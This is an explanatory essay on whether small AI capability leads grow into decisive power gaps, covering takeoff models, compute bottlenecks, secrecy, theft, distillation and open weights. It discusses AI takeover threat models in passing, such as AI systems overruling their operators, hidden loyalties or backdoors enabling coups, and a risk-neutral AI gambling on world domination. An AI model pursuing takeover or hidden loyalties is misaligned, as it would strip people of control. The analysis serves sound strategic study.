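# Unipolar and multipolar outcomes after transformative AI, and whether small capability leads become large power gaps

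## What the question is and how its parts connect

Unipolar and multipolar outcomes are two ways power could be distributed in the world after artificial intelligence becomes transformative. In a *unipolar outcome*, one actor or tightly bound coalition can overrule all others over the long term, for example because one government can switch off every other country's army. In a *multipolar outcome*, two or more actors can each hold out against the rest over the long term, as the United States and China could if each kept forces that the other could not disable. Much of the literature is about whether a developer or state that is only slightly ahead when the technology arrives will end up as the single dominant actor.

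*Transformative AI* is AI that changes the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Systems that could do most of a country's research and engineering would qualify, because the country's output would no longer depend on how many engineers it had. A *capability gap* is the difference in what two actors' AI systems can do at the same date. If one laboratory's system can design a chip unaided in March and its rival's cannot, there is a capability gap in March, even if the rival catches up by June. A *power gap* is the difference in two actors' ability to get their way when the other resists. For example, a state that can close its neighbour's ports without fearing retaliation has a large power gap over that neighbour. *Amplification* happens when a small capability gap produces a proportionally larger power gap. For example, a system only slightly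 better at finding software flaws might find the one flaw that gives access to a rival's whole command network.

*Decisive strategic advantage* is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term, from *Superintelligence* (2014), for a lead in technology and other means large enough for complete world domination. When KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, opened an online reading group's discussion of the idea, one member gave the example of the Spanish conquerors Cortés and Pizarro, who each brought down an empire with a few hundred men. Others objected that the conquests also depended heavily on epidemics, hostages and large numbers of local rebels. Daniel Kokotajlo, later known for his AI forecasts, replied that an AI could use human factions in the same way. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that what counts as such an advantage depends on the period, since what would have conquered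 the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction. A dangerous actor that could ruin everyone, itself included, could therefore still lack the advantage.

Finally, *defection* is when a group uses its own AI systems to break rules that others keep, or to seize power. For example, a state might sign a limit on AI training and secretly exceed it, or a few executives might build a hidden loyalty to themselves into their company's models.

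### From a lead to an outcome

The argument that small capability leads matter has four steps. First, a capability gap widens or shrinks. Second, whatever gap remains may or may not become a power gap. Third, the power gap determines how many powers survive. Fourth, the number of powers affects what a defecting group can achieve. Any of these steps can fail even if the others hold.

According to the usual argument, set out in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), any gap between the leader and the rest can only grow once AI systems do most of the work of AI research, because progress then compounds. But compounding alone widens only the absolute gap. Suppose two developers have capability scores of 100 and 80, and both double. The difference grows from 20 to 40, but the leader is still 1.25 times as capable, and if both grow at the same steady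 rate, the follower stays the same number of months behind. For the ratio to grow, the leader must improve at a higher percentage rate than the follower, either because being ahead helps it directly or because growth speeds up as capability rises. Even then, the follower may be able to copy advances it could not make itself.

Even if the gap widens, it may bring little power. In a review that *Superintelligence 8* quotes, the computer scientist Ernest Davis criticised Bostrom for assuming that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. The reading group debated an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need about a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. One member thought this too demanding, since a project that could defeat the major armies would not need to outproduce everybody. Paul Christiano, an AI safety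 researcher, replied that even a 10,000-fold rise would leave the team with a modest share of world output, and that a 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the world's militaries.

A small lead therefore becomes a large power gap only if some mechanism amplifies it. One possible mechanism is that a lead in one technology produces a lead in another. According to MinibearRex's 2012 summary of *Total Nano Domination*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, argued in 2008 that a small edge in nanotechnology might not be enough to take over the world, but that its holder could use it to make a major advance in robotics and so gain a great deal of power very fast. Christiano proposed a different mechanism, a sudden change in which resources matter. A company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources could end up with 90 percent if the one thing it owned, such as the capacity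 to do AI research, suddenly became what everyone needed. He thought this was unlikely, and even less likely if people saw it coming.

Even if one actor gains a large power gap, it may be unable or unwilling to establish lasting dominance. The United States alone had atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and the world did not become lastingly unipolar. A member of the reading group argued that it could have if the United States had attacked Soviet cities in the first year. Another replied that the Soviet Union had good air defences and had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. We can't test who was right, but both accepted that there was a gap in technology and disagreed about what the United States could have achieved with it. An actor may also choose not to keep power for itself. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a forum post that sketches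 possible endings, includes a story in which a state gets superintelligence first, holds a decisive strategic advantage, and uses it to give all humans a roughly equal say.

The link between the number of powers and whether defectors succeed is the least automatic. With one dominant power, no outside rival can stop a group that captures it. But capturing it may be hard. KatjaGrace observed that even if the United States could have dominated the world with its bombs, a small group inside the country would have struggled to do so. Bombs needed factory workers, crews and a chain of command, and AI systems that replaced those people would remove the obstacle. With several powers, rivals can resist a defector, but there are also more places where a defection can start.

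This route to a unipolar outcome requires several uncertain steps, so it is less likely than any one of them. Someone who thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the capability gap widens, a 70 percent chance that it then becomes a large power gap, and a 70 percent chance that the leader then permanently overrules everyone else should put the chance of a unipolar outcome by this route at about 34 percent. Expectations about the last step can also affect the first, because rivals who expect to lose in the end have reason to act early, and their actions change the capability gap.

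### Where the idea came from

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, called the unipolar end state a singleton. He defined it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and can control major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. It could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that its followers enforced on each other everywhere. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, and he listed a decisive lead in AI as one plausible way this could happen. He thought a singleton could end arms races, but that a bad one would harm a whole civilisation.

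Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued at length about whether a small group could get such a lead. The debate took place on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008, according to Dai and Crowley in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Hanson expected a gradual change like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with many inventors building on each other's work over decades, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Yudkowsky expected a single system to improve itself very fast.

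In *Total Tech Wars*, Hanson also objected that any big technology lets some people win more than others, so anyone can describe it as a war for total victory, and the description comes true once a substantial group believes it. Anyone who says AI is different therefore needs an argument that does not rely on this effect. Yudkowsky answered by distinguishing three kinds of technological landscape. On smooth ground, nobody can take everything, even if nobody shares. On steep ground, a leader who refuses to share pulls ahead as its gains compound, but sharing prevents this. Where there are cliffs, one further discovery gives its finder the option of taking over the world, regardless of what everyone shared beforehand. He conceded that belief in a total war can fulfil itself on steep ground, where he placed nanotechnology, but he placed AI among the cliffs. He also insisted that the option to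 take over is a property of the technology and implies nothing about whether its holder will use it.

Hanson doubted most that growth would be fast enough, doubling in an hour for instance, to outrun the lead times and reaction times of competing teams. This is still the right objection to examine, because a leader has to move fast relative to its rivals' responses, whatever its absolute speed. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* took up the same issue in 2014, using the speed of the takeoff to judge how likely one project was to get a decisive strategic advantage.

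By 2025 the vocabulary had reached security policy. Amadori and colleagues draw on a paper from the research organisation RAND about the national security problems of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most tasks humans do), on *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and on *Superintelligence Strategy* by Dan Hendrycks and others. They sort expert opinion into three doctrines, which differ mainly in where they think the chain breaks:

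- The *dominance doctrine* accepts all of it. The first actor with sufficiently advanced AI gets a self-reinforcing lead in research, turns it into weapons, and can disarm its opponents cheaply, while its operators keep control of the AI.
- The *extinction doctrine* accepts the runaway progress and denies the control. Somebody wins the race, or seems to, and the AI overrules the winner along with everyone else.
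- The *replacement doctrine* covers a wide range of views on which AI does much or most human work but gives no state the means to prevail over all others. Capability grows and amplification fails.

Amadori and colleagues, who work at the campaign group ControlAI and the AI company Conjecture, admit that many experts fit more than one category in the scheme. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, appears in all three. Political statements are even harder to classify. When the US vice-president, J.D. Vance, told a summit in Paris that his government would maintain American dominance in AI, he may have meant world supremacy or only market share. This ambiguity is itself dangerous, because a government that mistakes a rival's ordinary industrial policy for a bid for supremacy has reason to respond as if it were one.

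### Who can be ahead

A lead may belong to a state, a company, a coalition, or the AI systems themselves. Companies build the leading systems, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, maintains that the actual race to AGI is between mostly American companies and that the contest between the United States and China is largely a story told in the West. But a company keeps its lead only as long as a state allows it. In the 2008 debate, Carl Shulman thought any American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would probably nationalise the firm. Christiano later thought a dominant firm was more likely to have its assets taken by force than to start seizing other people's.

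Coalitions make it unclear how many powers there are. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* describes a scenario in which the nuclear states move all advanced AI development into one jointly inspected datacentre complex. It classes the result as multipolar because no nation can dominate, but Bostrom could class it as a singleton. The coalition counts as several powers if a member could leave and still defend itself, and as one if not.

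AI systems belong on the list because the attempt to win may hand power to them. The same post gives a rough two-thirds chance that the leading project tries for a unipolar outcome and a one-quarter chance that such an attempt avoids existential catastrophe, so the chance of a unipolar outcome without catastrophe is about 17 percent. For a multipolar outcome, the corresponding chances are one third and three quarters, or 25 percent overall. The remaining 58 percent is catastrophe, chiefly AI takeover while nations compete. These are one person's guesses, but they show how a unipolar outcome could be more likely to be attempted than a multipolar one and still be less likely to happen.

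A world can also be unipolar among states while the leading state is divided internally. Amadori and colleagues describe "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligent system subverts the political and military authority above them, perhaps through a backdoor planted by an engineer or a cyberattack. Foreign governments would still face one country that could overrule them all, but inside that country a laboratory, an army and an elected government might each be able to topple the others. Such a country is not yet a singleton by Bostrom's definition, which requires safety from internal as well as external threats.

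### Three ways to state a lead

Newspapers and governments usually express a lead as *lag*, the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current level. Two other measures are the ratio of the two sides' capability at a single date and the leader's chance of winning a conflict. These measures can move in different directions, and much disagreement about leads comes from mixing them.

If both sides' capability doubles at the same steady pace, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's is 2 raised to the power of the lag divided by the doubling time. Amadori and colleagues cite a finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that the length of task such models can complete doubles every seven months. At that pace, a six-month lag produces a ratio of about 1.8. METR's "Time Horizon 1.1" (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, which raises the ratio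 for the same lag to a little over 4. Task length is only one measure of capability, but the arithmetic explains why Aschenbrenner could write that a lead of mere months might be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion, when months could separate roughly human-level systems from far superhuman ones.

A *contest success function* is a formula that gives each side's chance of winning from the two sides' strengths. A common version gives the leader a chance of A^m / (A^m + B^m), where A is the leader's strength, B is the rival's, and m, the *decisiveness*, sets how strongly an edge in strength raises the chance of winning. The cases below are invented and assume that strength is proportional to capability, which Davis would dispute.

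| Case | Doubling time | Lag | Capability ratio | Decisiveness | Leader's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 12 months | 6 months | 1.4 | 1 | 59% |
| Fast progress | 3 months | 6 months | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Very fast progress, strong defences | 1 month | 3 months | 8 | 0.25 | 63% |

When progress goes from slow to fast, the follower's lag stays the same, but the ratio and the leader's chance of winning rise. When progress goes from fast to very fast, the lag halves and the ratio still doubles, but the leader's chance of winning falls because hidden missiles or hardened networks have made superior technology less of an advantage. Timing also matters because the leader may have to strike before the follower fields a defence.

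Even if the leader has a high chance of winning, what it does will also depend on how bad losing would be. A member of the 2014 reading group supposed that the United States, early in the atomic age, would have declined a bet with a 50 percent chance of world hegemony and a 50 percent chance of destruction. He added that an AI with no aversion to risk might take it.

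## How a lead in AI research can widen

In the fifth chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers whether there will be a single winner by comparing the length of the *takeoff* with the usual time gap between rival projects. The takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If it is shorter than the usual gap, the leading project finishes before anyone else has started. If it is much longer, several projects go through it at the same time and none is ever far ahead. According to *Superintelligence 6*, another discussion from the online reading group on the book, a slow takeoff in Bostrom's scheme lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one lasts months or years, and a fast one can be over in minutes.

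For the usual lag, Bostrom looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to build.

| Technology | First to have it | Lag of the other superpower |
|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | United States | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | United States | 4 months |
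| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States | 60 months |

Bostrom concluded that two projects would almost never go through a fast takeoff at the same time, that several would probably go through a slow one together, and that either could happen in a moderate one. His six historical cases are a small sample, and all of them needed factories and test sites, which software does not. He thought mathematical inventions might be a closer match for AI, and his example, public-key cryptography, still shows a lag of years. British government cryptographers knew the main ideas in the early 1970s, and academics found them independently in 1976 and 1978.

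Two takeoffs can overlap and still leave one winner. Bostrom supposes that a project needs nine months to get from human-level AI to the *crossover*, the point at which the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month head start would then reach strong superintelligence in month 12, three months before its rival reached the crossover. Bostrom compares them to two cyclists on a hill, one of whom reaches the top and starts rolling down while the other is still climbing.

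The argument depends heavily on what happens after the crossover. KatjaGrace pointed out that before then, most of the improvement in the leader's system comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast.

### Why the same lag can mean a growing ratio

Suppose two developers follow the same path of improvement, with the follower L years behind. The leader's capability today is Y(t) and the follower's is Y(t − L), so the ratio between them is the factor by which the leader has grown over the last L years. This factor stays constant if growth is exponential.

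Under *superexponential growth*, in which the percentage growth rate rises over time, the leader grows by a larger percentage in each successive period of L years, so the ratio rises. A simple example is dY/dt = kY², in which the percentage growth rate, kY, is proportional to the current level, Y. Its solution is Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is the starting level. With k = 0.05 a year and starting levels of 1.2 for the leader and 1.0 for the follower, the two developers progress as follows.

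| Year | Leader's level | Follower's level | Ratio | Leader's growth rate | Follower's growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 6% | 5% |
| 10 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 15% | 10% |
| 15 | 12 | 4 | 3 | 60% | 20% |
| 16 | 30 | 5 | 6 | 150% | 25% |

The lag stays at 3.3 years throughout because 1/Y falls by 0.05 every year for both developers. It starts at 1 for the follower and 0.833 for the leader, so the follower always needs 3.3 years to cover the difference of 0.167 and reach the leader's current level. The gap in Y still widens, because both developers are on the same steepening curve and the leader is further along it. This happens without sabotage, and without the leader being better at research than the follower is at the same level.

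The equation cannot hold forever, because under it the leader's level would become infinite in year 16.7. If both developers instead stop improving at a level of 30, the leader gets there in year 16 and the follower in year 19.3, when they are equal again. In this model, a small lead produces a large but temporary gap, which matters in the long run only if the leader uses that time to do something the follower cannot undo.

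Bostrom described a similar curve. He wrote the rate of improvement as *optimisation power*, the effort and skill going into the system, divided by *recalcitrance*, how hard the system is to improve. If recalcitrance is constant and the AI supplies all the effort, growth is exponential, and the ratio between two projects' capabilities would stay the same. In a second illustration, recalcitrance falls as the system improves. Outside effort alone doubles the system's capability every 18 months, but once the AI contributes as much as everyone else, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and capability grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months. If two projects follow that curve six months apart, the leader is 1.26 times as capable when its AI begins to contribute as much as everyone else, 2.3 times as capable a year after that point, and about 8 times as capable 17 months after it. Bostrom said that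 nobody yet knew how recalcitrance would behave.

### What AI research would have to be like

Growth of this kind needs a loop in which better AI speeds up the work of making better AI. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, distinguish three such loops: AI systems could improve AI software, design better chips, or help produce more chips. The software loop is the most dangerous for rivals because a single company can run it on machines it already owns, without waiting for new chips. If this loop alone makes AI progress accelerate, the result is called a *software intelligence explosion*.

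Whether progress in AI software accelerates depends on the return to research effort, r, which is the number of times the software's efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. If AI systems do all the research and the stock of chips is fixed, doubling the software's efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers. But ideas also get harder to find, and each doubling of total effort takes twice as much new effort as the one before.

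At r = 1 the two effects cancel. The research force doubles when the amount of work doubles, so every doubling takes as long as the last and growth is exponential. At r = 2 the research force quadruples while the work only doubles, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. At r = 0.5 each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the last, and progress slows down even though machines are doing all the work. Full automation of AI research therefore makes a lead grow in proportion only if r is above 1.

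The equation in the worked example favors a widening gap because it assumes that each further one percent of improvement takes the same effort, however advanced the system already is. In the model with a return of r, software efficiency Y grows at a rate proportional to Y raised to the power 2 − 1/r, so the exponent is only 1.5 when r = 2. With the same starting levels and the follower again growing at 5 percent a year initially, the leader then becomes six times as capable in year 34 instead of year 16. The ratio still rises, but rivals and governments have about twice as long to notice and react.

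In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) estimated the returns to software research and argued that they could be high enough for progress to accelerate. A later model, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, builds on this work and describes AI researchers that each think at 120 times human speed. The gap in ability between one of them and the best human expert is about three times the gap between the best expert and the median expert. The modellers call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the specific numbers.

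This caution is reasonable, since the estimates of r come from thin data. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a forum post, finds suggestive but very uncertain evidence that returns are increasing, and argues that the models behind such claims are misspecified. It favors targeted experiments over further analysis of the existing data. A commenter objected that even this may be the wrong approach, and would prefer to look at the tasks of AI research and ask what keeps machines from doing them, such as needing so much data or not continuing to learn while they work.

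A leader might also widen its lead through a single discovery that its rivals lack. Hanson, who had worked in AI research for nine years, doubted this. In a passage that KatjaGrace quotes, he wrote that he had never seen the choice between reasonable architectures make a huge difference, and that getting many details right mattered more. If he is right, a lead in AI is more likely to consist of many small improvements. These would be harder for a rival to steal all at once, but the rival could discover many of them independently.

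### Whether compute holds everyone back

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which uses *compute*, the processing power of large numbers of chips. If a company suddenly had a thousand times as many researchers but the same number of chips, most of the researchers might spend their time waiting for chips to become available.

Economists describe such cases with a *constant elasticity of substitution* function, a formula for combining two inputs when one can partly replace the other. With equal weights, it gives an effective research input of (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where K is compute, L is the amount of thinking done by people or machines, and ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. If compute stays at 1 while thinking increases from 1 to 1,000, the effective input rises from 1 to 266 when ρ is 0.5. When ρ is −1, it rises to just under 2, and further thinking can't raise it past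 2.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, centred its objection on this point, and Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes it. When ρ is below zero, a software-driven acceleration lasts only until compute becomes the bottleneck. Epoch knew of no good estimate of ρ for AI research, but argued that inputs are often hard to replace in other parts of the economy, which is some evidence that ρ is below zero in AI research too.

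Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how readily compute and labour can replace each other in AI research. They fitted two versions of a model to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In one version, compute and labour could readily replace each other, so an explosion driven by software alone looked possible. In the other, adding more of one was of little use without more of the other. Data on four companies over eleven years are too limited to show which version is right, and they all come from a period in which people did the research.

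Compute may not be a hard limit, because better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. Eth and Davidson point out that algorithmic progress has made training runs and experiments more efficient in the past, so the same chips may support more and more of them. In the formula, K then rises along with L without any new chips. But if the experiments that matter are always close in size to the largest current models, companies will use the efficiency gains to build bigger models, and chips will limit research as much as before.

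If software improvements speed up further improvements, a small company with slightly better ideas could pull ahead of a rich one. If compute is the limit, the advantage goes to whoever can afford the most chips, and a lead in ideas is valuable mainly for the money it can earn.

### Kokotajlo's argument from the Industrial Revolution

Many people who doubt that one project will dominate expect a "soft" takeoff, spread over years and many firms. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted their premise but disputed their conclusion. He adopted Christiano's forecast that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and still gave at least a 30 percent chance that a single project or AI would become able to take over the world, whether or not it chose to.

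Kokotajlo first asked how big a lead a state would have needed to conquer the world in the industrial era. He measured leads with the Elo ratings used in chess, where a player rated 400 points above another wins about 90 percent of the time. He guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points above both Poland and the entire world of around 1910. He claimed that over the last 300 years, the strongest state had several times been at least 400 points above the whole world of 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and fighter planes could keep shooting down planes 30 years older until they ran out of ammunition. A 30-year lead would therefore have been enough to conquer the world, but no state had one. He reasoned that if everything happens 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 3 years to 0.3 years should be enough.

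These ratings are guesses, as Kokotajlo said. One commenter disputed the German case, arguing that the army of 1939 depended on imported fuel and steel that the world of 1910 could not have supplied in the same quantity or quality, so its tanks would have advanced only until they ran out of fuel. Kokotajlo replied that Germany would have taken western Europe first and rebuilt its industry there, though he later acknowledged he might be wrong. Another commenter objected that the 30-year figure came from great powers, which were already a sizeable part of the world. An AI project that spends a billion dollars a year is about a hundred-thousandth of the world economy and would have to double some 17 times to match it.

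Kokotajlo uses a toy model to explain how one project could get so far ahead without making discoveries faster than all the others combined. Each project makes discoveries at its own rate and either publishes them or keeps them private. It can use all the public discoveries plus its own private ones. The project with the most private discoveries therefore has the most it can use, even though the others together discover far more, because they can't use each other's private discoveries. If it makes private discoveries slightly faster than its nearest rival, the gap between the two keeps growing. The gap grows even faster if each project's rate of discovery rises with the number of discoveries it can use.

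Discoveries spread through leaks, spying and sales. Kokotajlo thought that if research sped up by 10 to 100 times, leaks and spying would not speed up as much, because they depend on people working in ordinary institutions. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but built its first bomb four years after the United States did. He also thought that a leading project would feel little pressure to sell, since DeepMind was then losing about a billion dollars a year and its parent company kept funding it. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but a single company leaks less than a whole economy.

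In the scenario Kokotajlo found most plausible, the leading companies "go quiet" early in the takeoff and keep their discoveries to themselves. The front-runner is a year ahead, but leaks and sales cut its lead to six months. Kokotajlo equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of the industrial era, but a speed-up of 10 to 100 times gives only 5 to 50 years. Five years is far short of the 30 that his argument requires.

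Kokotajlo later described a more serious mistake in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA means decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If all projects keep their research secret, they are like identical cars accelerating onto a motorway one after another. The distance between them grows, but a car that started three seconds ahead is still three seconds ahead at full speed, which matches the constant lag in the worked example. If only 10 percent of the leader's new ideas come from its own laboratory and the rest come from public research, most of the acceleration is like a wind that pushes every car equally, and the lead in time shrinks sharply.

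In an invented example, a leader has 130 ideas and a follower has 100. The follower finds 10 a year, so it is three years behind. Research everywhere then speeds up about tenfold, and the leader gains 100 ideas a year while the follower gains 98, with 90 of them public in each case. After three years the leader has 430 ideas and the follower has 394. The gap has grown from 30 ideas to 36, but the follower is only about four months behind, and the leader's proportional advantage has fallen from 30 percent to 9 percent.

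Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong, and that holding a three-year lead through a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century. He still believed that a lead could become decisive if the research was unevenly distributed, and guessed that one company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant work at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough. When a reader asked whether the power to take over should depend on the lead in ideas instead of the lead in time, he agreed that it might. This is a difficulty for both versions of his argument, because the lead in time needed for dominance probably shrinks as progress speeds up, but the leader's actual lead in time may shrink just as fast.

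### Whether secrecy can pay for itself

Christiano had a different, economic objection. In his guest section for KatjaGrace, he had already argued that a small group with a new technology usually sells or leases it, because the technology is worth more when more people use it. In reply to Kokotajlo's post, he applied this to AI. He argued that companies let others use their inventions in exchange for payment, which funds more inventions, so a project that refuses to sell will soon have less technology than ordinary competitors that do. If the project's inventions make it far more productive than everyone else, he added, it could come to dominate just by selling products.

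Kokotajlo answered that this holds only in the long run. In the short run, investors and parent companies may fund a project for years, and his scenario needed only a few. He also doubted that anyone could achieve world domination through sales, since a company that grew so large would attract attention and be nationalised, taxed or copied.

But the short run may be brief if AI is making the economy boom. Suppose a secretive project starts with twice the research budget of a rival that sells its products. The secretive project's budget stays level, while the rival reinvests its earnings and doubles its budget every year. The rival matches the secretive project's budget after one year and spends four times as much after three. Kokotajlo came to accept this point. Anyone rich enough to fund the leading project this year would have little money relative to total AI funding a few years later,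 so a secretive project could have the most secrets and still lose its lead as its share of funding fell.

He then proposed that a state could do what a company could not. A government can tax the whole booming economy, including the firms that sell, and spend the revenue on a secret project that also uses the discoveries of research done in public. The project's budget would grow with the economy. Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress sped up. But he found it implausible that a company could do so. To have more compute than everyone else combined, a company would already have to account for a large fraction of the world's spending, and at that size it would look more like a coalition of states than a project.

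Kokotajlo and Christiano also disagreed about what drives AI progress. Kokotajlo emphasised conversation among a few gifted people, who can keep secrets, whereas Christiano emphasised compute, energy and data, which cost money. The dispute over ρ is partly the same dispute, because it concerns whether extra thinking can substitute for extra chips. If it can, a secretive laboratory with a fixed budget might stay ahead for some time. Otherwise, the laboratory would need revenue or taxes to buy more chips.

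Wei Dai, another participant, pointed out that a company can sell the use of an AI system without selling the means to build one, as Google does with its search engine. This weakens both sides' arguments. The leader can earn income while keeping its methods secret, so the penalty Christiano described for hoarding becomes much smaller. But the leader's customers also become more productive, and some of them may be its rivals.

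### What would show that the loop is running

The share of AI research that AI itself does is the simplest sign to look for, but a large share does not guarantee a large speed-up. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about a third faster. To double the speed, AI would have to halve the total time research takes, including the time spent waiting for experiments. Faster coding is also a poor guide, because a researcher who gets code in a minute instead of a day may still wait a week for the training run that tests it.

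If the feedback loop in AI research were already producing superexponential growth, measures of capability should be bending upwards. METR's newer, shorter doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete would fit such a bend, but heavier spending on chips could produce the same result even if AI had done none of the research. Test scores could also hide an acceleration, because a steady rise in points does not necessarily mean a steady rise in capability.

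Faster AI research would not by itself widen the gap between companies. If a follower can rent AI systems nearly as good as the ones the leader uses, both get much of the speed-up. But if the leader keeps its best research system for internal use for six months, its advantage will be larger the more that system speeds up its work.

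## How a lead shrinks through copying, leaks and open models

A developer that keeps its best system for internal use will still lose part of its lead, because rivals can read what it publishes, hire its staff, steal its files, and train their own models on its products' outputs. This spread of a leader's technology to others is called *diffusion*. If diffusion closes a capability gap within months, the leader has only those months to turn its advantage into a lasting one. Ideas can spread within a day, but practical skill moves only with the people who have it, and a follower still needs its own chips and data centres.

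### Published results and departing staff

Followers often benefit most from learning that a method works. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes two cases. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering), several other laboratories built their own within months, some using several times less training compute. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, although little information about it was public.

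Even a follower that understood a new model perfectly on the day of its release would have to train its own. Epoch AI assumes that this takes about three months, while the leader keeps improving. Followers also need to run experiments to find out which details matter. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which they probably wouldn't do if they could copy the leaders' findings. A leader can also read its followers' papers and apply the ideas using more chips.

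Papers leave out much of what makes a large training run succeed, and employees take that knowledge with them when they change jobs. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri (2025) notes that trade-secret law can protect particular facts but not the general know-how an employee takes to the next employer. He cites figures showing that 47 percent of top AI researchers in 2022 had Chinese undergraduate backgrounds, and that a third of AI-skilled workers with one to five years' experience had changed jobs in the past year. These figures don't show which direction people move. Epoch AI puts junior researchers' pay at about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and adds that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions tend to stay. Staff movement may therefore keep the leading American companies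 close in capability while drawing talent away from followers abroad.

### Theft

A thief could steal a model's *weights*, the numbers learned in training, or the methods used to create it. With the weights and enough chips, the thief could run the model immediately but would learn little about how to train a better one. To benefit from stolen methods, the thief would have to train its own model first, but the methods can improve every model it trains from then on.

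Abiri cites two leaks from 2023. The weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March, and outsiders soon built many variants of it. A breach at OpenAI exposed details of its internal AI development. He also counts incidents that affected hundreds of thousands of ChatGPT users, but these are weaker evidence, because a stolen login gives access to a customer's account but doesn't help anyone build a rival model.

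Even a perfect theft of weights is a one-time gain. If the leader's capability doubles every four months, its system will be twice as capable as the thief's four months after the theft, unless the thief has used the stolen copy to speed up its own research.

### Training on a rival's answers

A rival can get some of the same benefit without breaking in. In *distillation*, a developer sends a stronger model large numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This needs little data. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens (fragments of words) are enough to distil DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's model Claude. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Anthropic has accused several Chinese laboratories of distillation on an industrial scale. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses,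 and by mid-2026 American AI companies were asking Washington to regulate the practice, according to Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026).

Some abilities copy better than others. R1 scores 97.3 percent on MATH, a mathematics test, and 71.5 percent on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. A version distilled into a model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) scores 94.3 and 62.1 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scores 83.9 and 33.8 percent. The smallest copy therefore keeps most of the mathematics score but less than half of the science score.

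Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the compute a follower needs by several times, but probably not by ten times, which is roughly how far behind many Chinese and open-model companies are. One reason is that models learn to reason across many settings largely through trial and error, so a follower still has to build practice environments and pay for its own training. A leader can also restrict access, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it released Mythos Preview only to selected partners. Followers then have nothing to copy until a weaker public model appears.

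### Open weights

Some developers publish their models' weights deliberately. Anyone can then run and modify the model, and the developer can't monitor its use, withdraw it or stop people from removing its safeguards. Abiri reports that 65.7 percent of the foundation models released in 2023 were open, up from 44.4 percent in 2022. But these figures include models of any quality, and the best models have mostly stayed closed.

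Companies that publish their models' weights are usually behind the frontier, so their releases help the leader's nearest rival less than they help everyone further back, including small states and criminals. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings, includes one from August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year or less. It also describes a test of GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Although the model was months behind the frontier, it turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 per attack.

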